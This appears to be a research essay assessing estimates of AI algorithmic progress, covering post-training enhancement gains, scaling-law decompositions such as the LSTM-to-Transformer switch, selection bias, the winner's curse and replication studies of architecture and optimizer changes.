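Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024), in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how fast the combined gain grows. They did the work for SaferAI, which assesses risks from advanced AI. Someone who steals or downloads a model can keep adding new techniques to it for years, so an assessment made at release may soon be out of date.

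They began with the gains published by Davidson and colleagues, added several more, and reduced most of them to reflect an imagined average task. For example, they cut WebGPT's gain on question answering from about 20 to 8 because they judged WebGPT useful for two of five kinds of task. They then combined the gains in two stages.

1. Within a category such as tools, they raised each new gain to a power between 0 and 1, which they call its composability, before multiplying. DeepMind's retrieval system has a gain of 2 and a composability of 0.2 because it resembles WebGPT, so the total rises from 8 to only 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9.
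2. They ranked the five category totals from highest to lowest and multiplied them with shrinking exponents: total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴), with M = 0.6.

By late 2023 the category totals were 169 for data, 161 for answer selection, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. A line through the combined totals since 2020 rises tenfold a year. The last column of the next table shows what the paper's formula gives for those five numbers.

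| Constant M | Growth per year | Combined gain, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4× | 1,200 |
| 0.45 | 6× | 5,700 |
| 0.6 | 10× | 46,000 |
| 0.8 | 40× | 2.4 million |
| 1 (plain multiplication) | not given | 860 million |

Lifland and colleagues consider any constant from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, so their total is uncertain by a factor of 2,000. They call the constant arbitrary and the composability figures highly subjective, and ask readers not to take the tenfold rate too seriously. Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold gain per year is below their lowest rate.

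The table of gains also seems to contain a mistake. The data total jumps from 30 to 134 at a technique with a composability of zero, which should have left the total unchanged. Correcting this lowers the central estimate from 46,000 to about 19,000. Even then, GPT-3 with every technique of 2023 would match a plain model trained on 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, around 60 times as much as recent frontier runs, which is very hard to believe.

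They chose not to set the constant lower because of one result on HotpotQA. They had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, but they estimate that ReAct adds 9 points, LATS 39, and the two together 49, almost exactly the sum. However, Davidson and colleagues treat the same 39 points as LATS's lead over ReAct, not over a plain prompt, so the result may not properly test how the two gains combine.

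The forecast also doesn't hold running costs fixed. Later scaffolds call the model many more times, so part of the yearly growth comes from spending more on each answer. Lifland and colleagues expected the techniques they had missed to roughly offset this, and concluded that the next step was to test combinations of techniques on a fixed model.

Later work covers parts of that programme. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) held the model fixed but compared finished scaffolds instead of adding techniques one by one. In a more recent essay on scaffolding, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list seven groups of parts that such a study could vary, including how the scaffold trims long histories, what it stores in memory, which written instructions it supplies and when it calls other models. Just switching each group on or off gives 128 combinations.

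### What would show a ceiling

There must be some limit to how much cheap techniques can improve a given model. Lifland and colleagues think it's practically impossible for them to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. If so, their total gain for GPT-2 on that task is equivalent to less than a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. This is an intuition about two models that are very far apart, and we can't infer from it where the limit is for a current model.

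The gain from answer selection has a measurable limit. Selection can't help when none of the programs a model writes is correct, so for a given number of attempts, the share of problems solved can't exceed the share with at least one correct program. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports that clustering still fell far below this limit. More attempts raise the limit, so it applies only for a fixed amount of inference compute.

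To test all techniques together, researchers could freeze one model, limit one-time and running compute, and add whatever they could invent over several years. If the best score stopped rising, the benchmark might have become too easy, or its problems might be beyond every current method. To rule this out, the researchers would apply the same techniques to models trained with more compute. If the larger models were still improving on the benchmark while the frozen model's score stayed flat, that would indicate a ceiling on how much the techniques can improve the frozen model.

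Developers have little reason to run this experiment. Aaron Scher estimates that a base model stays current for a little under a year and a flagship post-trained version for only a few months, so effort spent on an old model is soon wasted. His example is the claim that today's best models could automate 95 per cent of AI research tasks if a strong team worked on those models for four years with a tenth of their pre-training compute. He writes that most people would call this claim false, but that nobody can show that it is.

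## How much of measured progress a few innovations explain

Gundlach and colleagues attribute almost 90 per cent of the efficiency gain they can explain, measured on a log scale, to two changes, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better split between model size and data. This differs from the common picture of algorithmic progress as a steady stream of inventions that each slightly reduce the compute needed for training. Their result depends on extending curves fitted to very small models by many orders of magnitude, and the total gain they are trying to explain is also very uncertain.

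### The total to be explained

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving in compute for image classification between 2012 and 2019 is about 1.7× a year. The rate depends heavily on the target accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed to label 60 per cent of images correctly at the first guess halved every 7.7 months (a gain of about 2.9× a year), while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every 0.67 months (about 250,000× a year). Only the newest models reached 88 per cent, so the faster rate probably comes from a few models released close together.

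Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing a target by fitting one formula to the losses of about 231 language models published since 2012:

L = A / (N × e^(a·t))^α + B / (D × e^(b·t))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. In the formula, a later model counts as having more parameters and training tokens than it really has, and the constants a and b set how fast that advantage grows. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b.

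They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extended this trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues use this figure as the total to be explained, but describe it as covering 2012 to 2023.

The 22,000 figure is much less certain than it looks. It implies a halving time of about 7.5 months over nine years. A halving time of 8.4 months would give a total of 7,400, and the ends of the interval give about 190 and 17 million. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive and note that they never observed a gain of even 10,000 in their data.

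More recent estimates use benchmarks instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave every model a capability c and every benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and chose the values that best predicted the scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test, so researchers can estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen. The main estimate was about 6× a year.

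Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate has a median of 16× a year. He chose levels of capability and tracked how much less compute later models needed to reach them. Epoch AI lists these estimates with their ranges, which are very wide:

| Estimate | Performance measure | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classification | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
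| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Several levels of capability | 16× | 2× to 200× (around his overall guess of 20×) |

Tracking the model that used the least training compute at each performance level can give badly wrong estimates of progress when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

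In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 study, estimates that progress is around 10× a year once post-training is included. This is his best guess, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

### Good methods and large budgets

The estimates for language models all come from models that developers chose to train, and developers don't choose their budgets at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this biases the 2024 estimate. The formula for that estimate assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year, but some are ahead of others, and a laboratory may decide how much data to use after seeing how well its methods work.

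If well-funded laboratories have both more data and better methods, estimates of this kind will understate how much better methods contribute to progress. The formula contains only the amount of data, so the estimated effect of data includes some of the effect of the methods. That leaves less of the improvement over time to be explained by better methods.

The bias can also go the other way. A laboratory with excellent methods may release the leading model without using much data, while a weaker rival uses more to try to catch up. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the estimate of progress is too high.

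Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, setting the true rate of progress at 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when better methods were paired with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93 per cent when they were paired with less (−0.5). The size of the error depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously.

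There is some evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same, but the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. The study divides by this exponent to calculate the yearly rate of progress, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that it may overstate the rate by a factor of about nine.

The correction divides the rate of exponential growth by nine, which reduces the total gain from 22,000-fold to its ninth root, about 3-fold. Nine years of innovation would then have produced a smaller gain than the 7.9-fold one that Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and modern Transformers in very small models, so the full correction is hard to believe.

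Part of the difference between 0.04 and 0.37 is probably also due to the formula that Ho and colleagues preferred in 2024, which has no term for irreducible loss. Leaving out this term makes the fitted curve flatter, but it flattens the effects of both time and data, so the ratio between them, which determines the rate of progress, changes much less. When Ho and colleagues added the term, their halving time barely changed.

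Whitfill recommends experiments in which the researcher chooses each model's methods and amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments, but only with small models.

### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same collection of web text. They based the LSTM on a strong recipe from just before the Transformer appeared. Their one change was to remove dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. With plenty of web text, dropout only hurt performance, and removing it lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

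These are their fitted curves for the reducible loss, including the two Transformer curves mentioned earlier:

| Architecture | Reducible loss at training compute C |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 / C^0.067 |
| Early Transformer | 74.9 / C^0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 / C^0.093 |

The LSTM curve is flatter than the other two, so LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows. To compare their results with the figure of 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a large training run in 2023 according to a long-run trend. They also included the gain from the better split between model size and data, and a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They took the factor of 2 from other papers because such models are hard to test at small sizes.

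| Change | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer that follows the 2020 rule for model size | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Four newer Transformer components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 | 100% |

The published curves provide a rough check on the 352. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the early Transformer has a reducible loss of about 0.81. The LSTM needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same loss, or 1,400 times as much compute. The Transformer curve already includes the gain from a good split between model size and data, and dividing by that factor of 3.7 leaves about 380. Rounding in the exponents can easily explain the difference from 352.

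This check also suggests that Gundlach and colleagues' total is the catch-up factor, the extra compute an LSTM would need to catch up, although they define the gain as compute saved. The compute saved is much smaller. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have a reducible loss of about 1.31, and the early Transformer reaches that loss with 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which saves a factor of about 230 instead of 1,400. Multiplying by the 2.6 for the other changes gives a total saving of about 600.

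If the total is 3,360, a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained relative to the original estimate's central value of 22,000. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, which left a factor of 3.2. Its other total, 21,400, was for the larger training runs of 2025, so its closeness to 22,000 is a coincidence. Since the original estimate could be anywhere from 190 to 17 million, coming within a factor of 6.5 of its central value is only weak evidence that the list of innovations is nearly complete.

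### Why the Transformer is worth 7 in one account and 352 in another

The 2024 study also estimated that the Transformer contributed a gain of 7.2 (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20 per cent of the total on a log scale. The estimate from Gundlach and colleagues is about 50 times as large, even though they count only the part that remains under the 2020 rule.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each study treats scale. In the 2024 study's formula, the Transformer reduces loss by a fixed percentage, estimated at 4.6 per cent. If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, the extra improvement can only show up in the term for calendar time, so benefits from training larger Transformers look like new inventions.

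Because innovations could make the curve steeper, Ho and colleagues tested versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over the years. These versions predicted the losses of models left out of the fit almost as well as the preferred version did. It is therefore hard to tell from historical data alone whether developers were finding new improvements or getting more out of old ones.

The 7.2 also depends on the fitted curve being very flat, with loss falling very slowly as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a steeper curve to modern Transformers, with an exponent of 0.093. On that curve, a 4.6 per cent cut in reducible loss is equivalent to using about 1.7 times as much compute.

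### How much depends on the LSTM's slope

The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. Anson Ho objects that the first version extrapolated the results by more than five orders of magnitude, to 10²³ FLOP, and that the rate at which the gap grows might change at larger scales. The catch-up factor requires an even longer extrapolation, because it depends on the LSTM curve being right at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 200 million times the compute of the largest LSTM tested.

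The exponents of the modern Transformer and the LSTM differ by 0.026. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total changes if that difference is 25 per cent (only 0.0065) larger or smaller. They held the predicted loss fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had measurements, and changed only the slope. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

When they instead kept the numerator of the curve fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This second test is harsher than necessary because it also changes the predicted losses at scales where they had measurements.

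The statistical error in the LSTM's exponent, about 0.001, only measures how well a straight line on a log scale fits these particular runs. It doesn't cover the possibility that someone could have trained the LSTMs better, so a change of 0.0065 isn't necessarily excessive.

Researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older optimizer, was much worse than newer optimizers for training Transformers, until others found that it does reasonably well with small batches and the right settings. Under those conditions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the newer optimizer AdamW was only 1.67 times as efficient as SGD. They also found very little published work on how to scale up LSTMs, and a better way to do so could similarly shrink the Transformer's advantage by a considerable amount.

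Evidence from other studies is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite research on speech in which Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but also a study of several architectures, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid, that found little difference in how they improved with more data. Gundlach and colleagues' own exponent for Transformers is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, but Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different text and a different tokenizer.

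The gap could also be larger than measured, because Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. Transformers may be better than older architectures at using long passages, so a comparison on sequences of more than 1,000 tokens might favour them more.

In all these sensitivity tests, the switch to Transformers and the better split still accounted for most of the total. So the ranking of the innovations is much more reliable than the size of the total, provided the LSTM curve really is flatter.

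### The same models can show rapid progress or none

When an innovation becomes more valuable with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' gain over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers, which use all of their parameters for every token, stays at a factor of 2.

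The exponents explain the 63 per cent figure. The catch-up factor over an LSTM grows with training compute C roughly as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39. Compute for the largest runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, so the gain grows by a factor of 4.2^0.39, or about 1.7, a year. This matches the published rate to within the uncertainty of the exponents. The growth can continue without new inventions as long as developers keep training larger Transformers and researchers keep comparing them with LSTMs.

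Rapid past progress relative to an old algorithm is therefore a poor guide to how much next year's algorithms will improve on today's. The current method is a more useful baseline for forecasts. Measured against it, there is no progress until someone finds an improvement or an existing improvement starts to help at a larger scale.

The choice of reference also affects how researchers divide the credit between algorithms and compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training compute had grown about a million-fold since 2014. Combined with the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain, this made effective compute 22 billion times as large. Compute accounted for just under 60% of that growth on a log scale. But if most of the algorithmic gain appeared only because developers scaled up Transformers, it also depended on the growth in compute, so the two contributions can't be fully separated.

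### What the list leaves out

Mixture-of-experts may explain a larger share of measured progress. In August 2026, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Tillman, cited two studies in which the gain from this design grows with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates conflict, but both are well above the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

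Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and reduce the log share of the LSTM-to-Transformer switch from 72 to 63 per cent. A few innovations, now three, would still explain most of the total, but progress measured against ordinary Transformers would no longer be zero.

The total also leaves out better data. Most estimates of its gain fall between a factor of 2 and 12, so it could account for the missing factor of 6.5, but those estimates come from benchmarks, while the 22,000 comes from loss on fixed texts. The 2024 study can't show whether it does, because its formula doesn't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

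The total also leaves out tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found a badly suited tokenizer can raise training costs by 68 per cent, but they considered the historical evidence too weak to include. Other innovations save time or make training more stable without reducing the number of operations, so a measure based on operations doesn't capture their benefits.

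Progress in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, has come mostly from small improvements rather than a few large innovations. Contestants try to train a model the size of GPT-2 Small to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as quickly as possible. Because the model size and data don't change, nobody can win by scaling up an old innovation or finding better text. The record has fallen many times, at an uneven pace.

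This shows that many small changes can add up even without scaling. However, the contest measures time, and some of the improvement comes from software that runs the same operations faster. In 2024, for example, installing a newer version of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, made training 9 per cent faster. The record times therefore can't be converted directly into compute-equivalent gains. They also don't show how much the improvements would help a model thousands of times larger.

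Anson Ho accepts that scale-dependent innovations probably explain a large part of measured progress, but he isn't convinced that they explain all of it. At 10× a year, progress over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would amount to a million-fold gain, yet the two models' algorithms look fairly similar. He thinks better data must also be important. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than innovations whose value depends on growing compute.

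### Whether prompts and scaffolds have a share

The two innovations that contributed most to progress in the decomposition were cheap to adopt, but developers who can afford large training runs get most of the benefit.

Anyone with access to a finished model can use prompts and scaffolds, but these techniques account for none of the 22,000. That figure is based on how well models predict ordinary text, and the 2024 study deliberately left out techniques applied after pre-training. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain of about 9 on school mathematics problems. The logarithm of 9 is 22 per cent of the logarithm of 22,000, but this percentage is meaningless because the gain from prompting isn't part of that total.

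Totals based on benchmarks are a better match in principle. The 2025 estimates by Ho and colleagues and by Scher include some of the effect of post-training, because they use the scores of finished models. But nobody has broken these totals down into individual innovations.

To calculate a meaningful share for prompting, researchers would have to measure the total gain on a set of tasks, with and without the prompt, at the same training compute. The result would apply only to those tasks.

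### Progress without more compute

If past gains depended on larger training runs, progress might slow when compute stops growing. Forethought compares two figures from the first version of the decomposition. Innovations between 2017 and 2025 raised efficiency 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but would have raised it only 155-fold if every run had been limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP. The time needed to double efficiency would have been about 13 months instead of about 7.

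Even the factor of 155 comes mostly from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. At that scale, the other changes together improve efficiency by a factor of about 3, so without the switch, efficiency would have doubled only about once every five years.

The speed of progress at a fixed level of compute depends on the level, so these figures don't show that it is always slow. On the same assumptions, a developer who already had 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017 could have obtained the entire gain of 21,400 by 2025 without using more compute. Existing innovations don't become more valuable while compute is fixed, but developers can still find new ones that work well at their current scale.

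An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the extreme case in a simple model. Economists usually take AI capability to be the quality of algorithms, A, multiplied by training compute, T. The appendix considers an alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help here only as long as A is smaller than T, so capability cannot exceed T². If compute stays at 1,000 units, raising A from 10 to 1,000 raises capability from 10,000 to 1 million, but raising A further has no effect.

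The appendix presents this as an extreme, not as a description of AI today. Gundlach and colleagues found a widening gap between two architectures in small models, and the size of that gap at the frontier is an extrapolation. The appendix therefore overstates their result when it says they showed "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong.

Much of the interest in this question comes from the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more computing hardware. Researchers usually model this with a number r, where doubling the total research effort to date multiplies training efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each round of improvement can speed up the next.

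Anson Ho sees two errors in earlier estimates of r. They assumed that efficiency grows 3× a year, which he now considers too low, and a higher rate would raise r. But they also counted gains from larger training runs as gains from research, which makes r too high. On balance, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before looking into the evidence, but he doesn't rule it out. AI researchers might find innovations that work well without more compute, or make large gains by improving data.

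Forethought also gives arguments in both directions. If progress at fixed compute was slower in the past than people believed, that is a reason to expect slow progress in future. But if each new scale of compute makes different innovations worthwhile, past progress is weak evidence of how many are waiting at scales that researchers have barely explored. If an explosion began after compute had reached 10³² FLOP, there might be many improvements to find that aren't available at 10²⁷ FLOP.

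Larger runs may also make innovations easier to notice. An idea with a threefold gain today could have a 100-fold gain at a larger scale, where even a clumsy version would clearly beat a carefully tuned older method. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer. By 2026, a badly built Transformer might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so somebody would almost certainly notice it.

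This affects proposals to limit AI development. One draft international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, five years of research would make a capped run as effective as one 243 times larger today. If much of the threefold rate came from growing compute, the cap would stay effective for longer and restricting research would be less necessary. Restricting research while compute kept growing would also be less effective, because larger runs would keep making new innovations worthwhile and easier to find.

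The argument for relying on a compute cap is weaker for data and post-training. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably works better at larger scales but finds no conclusive evidence for this. It also cites a study in which filtering data helped less as compute grew. Innovations that don't need growing compute could keep improving models under a cap, and existing decompositions of recent progress don't measure how much of it came from these innovations.

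## How hindsight and selection inflate the tally

A list of well-known innovations with the gains their inventors reported will usually overstate how much those innovations helped. Davidson and colleagues took the data for each technique from a single paper, usually the one that introduced it, and calculated the gain at the scale tested in that paper. Gundlach and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring most of their gains themselves, but they still chose what to measure years after the field had decided which innovations mattered.

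### How selection affects a published gain

Researchers try many ideas and mostly publish the ones that worked. An estimate of how much less compute today's models need can leave out the failures, because nobody uses them, but a prediction of what the next hundred experiments will bring has to count them.

Selection also tends to inflate the reported size of each success. Every measured gain is partly luck, since the same model trained twice from different random starting points will score slightly differently. Researchers are more likely to publish an idea that had a lucky run, so published gains are too high on average even if everyone is honest.

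Authors also choose their own tests and baselines. Davidson and colleagues warn that they may be tempted to report the metrics and datasets that exaggerate their contribution. Inventors may also spend weeks adjusting the settings of a new method and then copy the baseline's settings from an older paper. This inflates the gain in a predictable way:

true gain = reported gain / gain available from tuning the baseline

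If better settings would have made the baseline twice as efficient, a reported gain of 2x is really a gain of 1x, which means no improvement.

Another kind of selection is specific to compute-equivalent gains, which require a comparison with a plain model trained on more compute. Davidson and colleagues think authors are more likely to publish this comparison when it makes their method look good. Surveys are then more likely to include papers in which the plain model improves little with more compute, which makes the method's gain enormous. By their estimates, Minerva's extra training had a gain of about 5 on one benchmark and 1,700 on another, so a survey's result can depend almost entirely on which comparison was published.

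Most researchers test new ideas on small models because it's cheaper. Some gains shrink as models grow, so these tests can overstate them. The tests can also understate gains, since chain-of-thought prompting and several other techniques help large models more.

### The winner's curse in numbers

Picking the best-looking results leads to an overestimate that statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas and express each gain as a base-2 logarithm, so that 0 means no change and 1 means a doubling of efficiency. The true log gains follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so about two-thirds of the ideas multiply efficiency by between 0.81 and 1.23. The researchers measure each idea once, with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 0.3, and keep the five with the highest measured gains.

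1. The measured log gains vary more than the true ones, because they include the errors. Their standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.424.
2. The best five of 100 draws from a bell curve lie 2.02 standard deviations above the mean on average. The winners' measured log gains therefore average 2.02 × 0.424, or 0.857, which is a gain of 2^0.857, or about 1.8 each.
3. Multiplying the five gains gives 2^(5 × 0.857), or about 19.5.
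4. Real differences between ideas account for half of the variance in the measurements, and errors account for the other half. On average, only half of each winner's log gain is real. That leaves 0.428, or a true gain of about 1.35 each.
5. Multiplying the five true gains gives 2^(5 × 0.428), or about 4.4.

Judging by the list of winners, research made training almost 20 times as efficient, but the real figure is 4.4. The list also makes it seem that a typical idea brings a gain of 1.8, although the average idea tried brought no gain.

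Step 4 is an example of a shrinkage correction. When the average idea has no effect, the general form is:

k = variance of true log gains / (variance of true log gains + variance of errors)

corrected gain = (measured gain)^k

Here k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, so the corrected gain is the square root of 1.81, or 1.35. If the researchers averaged four runs of each idea, the standard deviation of the error would fall to 0.15 and k would rise to 0.8. The five winners would then appear to give about 1.6 each but would really give 1.46. Their true gains would multiply to 6.5 instead of 4.4, because with less noise the researchers would also pick better ideas.

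The bell curve is a simplification, because a few ideas may be far better than the rest. An error of this size could hardly make a useless idea look like the roughly sixfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and early Transformers. Small gains therefore need much more shrinking than very large ones. The correction also deals only with random error. An untuned baseline inflates every comparison made against it, and averaging more runs does not remove that bias.

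Calculating k requires knowing how much all the ideas varied, including the failures, which published tallies rarely record. It's often simpler to measure the winners again, because luck in a new run isn't biased in their favour.

### Repeating tests of architecture changes

Researchers found weak baselines in language modelling before the Transformer became dominant. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retuned several older architectures and found that well-tuned ordinary LSTMs outperformed newer designs. Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM largely on this work, and a weaker recipe would have made the Transformer's gain look even larger. They also cite a 2016 study by Greff and colleagues, which found that many LSTM variants brought little benefit.

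In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) then put the Transformer through the same kind of test. They rebuilt many proposed changes in one shared codebase and compared them with a 223-million-parameter baseline. They generally kept the number of either parameters or operations about the same, and with few exceptions left the training settings unchanged. They trained each version on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it to answer questions, summarise articles and perform language-understanding tasks. In a separate test, they trained the models to translate from English to German.

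Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Many of those that helped were minor, such as a different activation function, or made the model larger or slower. Others had been developed in the same codebase, which suggests that a gain can depend on details of the implementation. To check their own code for mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review it. The six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

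The changes that passed the test included SwiGLU, RMS normalisation and mixture-of-experts models, and all three appear in the accounting by Gundlach and colleagues. A controlled comparison in 2021 could therefore identify several lasting improvements without hindsight.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer proposals. They describe 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline, so they tested 19. For each change, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and averaged its accuracy on twelve benchmarks.

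The baseline was trained three times to measure how much scores vary by chance. It averaged 48.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. If a difference of more than two standard deviations counts as real, six changes improved the model, six made it worse and seven had no clear effect.

But if 19 useless changes each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the 5 per cent threshold by 19, the number of tests, a standard precaution called the Bonferroni correction. Two improvements passed the stricter threshold. Softpick, which makes the model ignore words that receive little attention, added 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation steps, added 0.7. HybridNorm then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

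The plain model with 3 billion parameters took about 2.5 times as much compute as the smaller one and scored 1.6 points higher. A straight line through those two scores gives a rough conversion from points to compute. On that line, Softpick's improvement is equivalent to using about 1.7 times as much compute. One standard deviation of chance variation is equivalent to using 1.13 times as much, so a single run can't reliably detect a true gain of 10 per cent.

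Softpick's gain doesn't seem to have been luck. Its first run beat the baseline average by 0.93 points, and two more runs beat it by an average of 0.89.

Results from the larger models also weaken the paper's negative conclusion. Zhao and colleagues trained seven promising changes to completion at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best had shown no clear effect at 1.2 billion. All seven comparisons share one baseline run, so an unusually poor run would make every change look better, but even the smallest difference is more than four times the standard deviation measured at the smaller size. The strict threshold guards against false successes but also rejects some small, real improvements.

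A failed replication can also be the replicators' fault. When Zhao and colleagues tested HyperConnections, it did much worse than the baseline, but they had left out part of the design because their shared code couldn't support it. Its inventors reported benefits in far larger models.

### Repeating tests of optimizers

Claims about optimizers are easier to compare, because their inventors usually report a speed-up over the same standard optimizer, AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten such claims. Eight are for a 2× speed-up, one is for 1.4× and one is for 3×.

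They compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including several from that list, and tuned them all with the same procedure:

1. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until nothing helped.
2. They trained models with 130, 300 and 520 million parameters on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text, retuning the settings that mattered most.
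3. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer. The speed-up is that number divided by the tokens the other optimizer used.
4. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best settings from the smaller models. A full search for AdamW at this size lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the predicted settings.

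When model size is fixed, compute is proportional to tokens, so the ratio in step 3 is a compute-equivalent gain for models of that size. The ratio leaves out the optimizers' own computation, which can be kept under 10 per cent.

No optimizer had a gain above about 1.4. The gains from Muon and SOAP, two of the best, fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. On benchmarks at that size, the model trained with Muon averaged 67.0 per cent and the one trained with AdamW averaged 67.2. A curve fitted to the results predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

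Weak baselines explain much of the difference between the original claims and the measurements by Wen and colleagues. Many earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as efficient on a model with 100 million parameters, enough to account for an entire claimed twofold speed-up. The claim closest to their measurements was a 1.4-fold speed-up for SOAP, whose inventors had tuned AdamW separately. Some papers also compared optimizers partway through training, although the ranking can reverse as the learning rate falls towards the end.

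Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the gain declines with model size. They argue that the new optimizers may look worse on larger models because researchers can't tune them carefully there. They worked out how two settings, the learning rate and weight decay, should change as models grow, and then found a steady gain of about 1.4× for the optimizers Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain quickly disappeared when the settings were scaled incorrectly.

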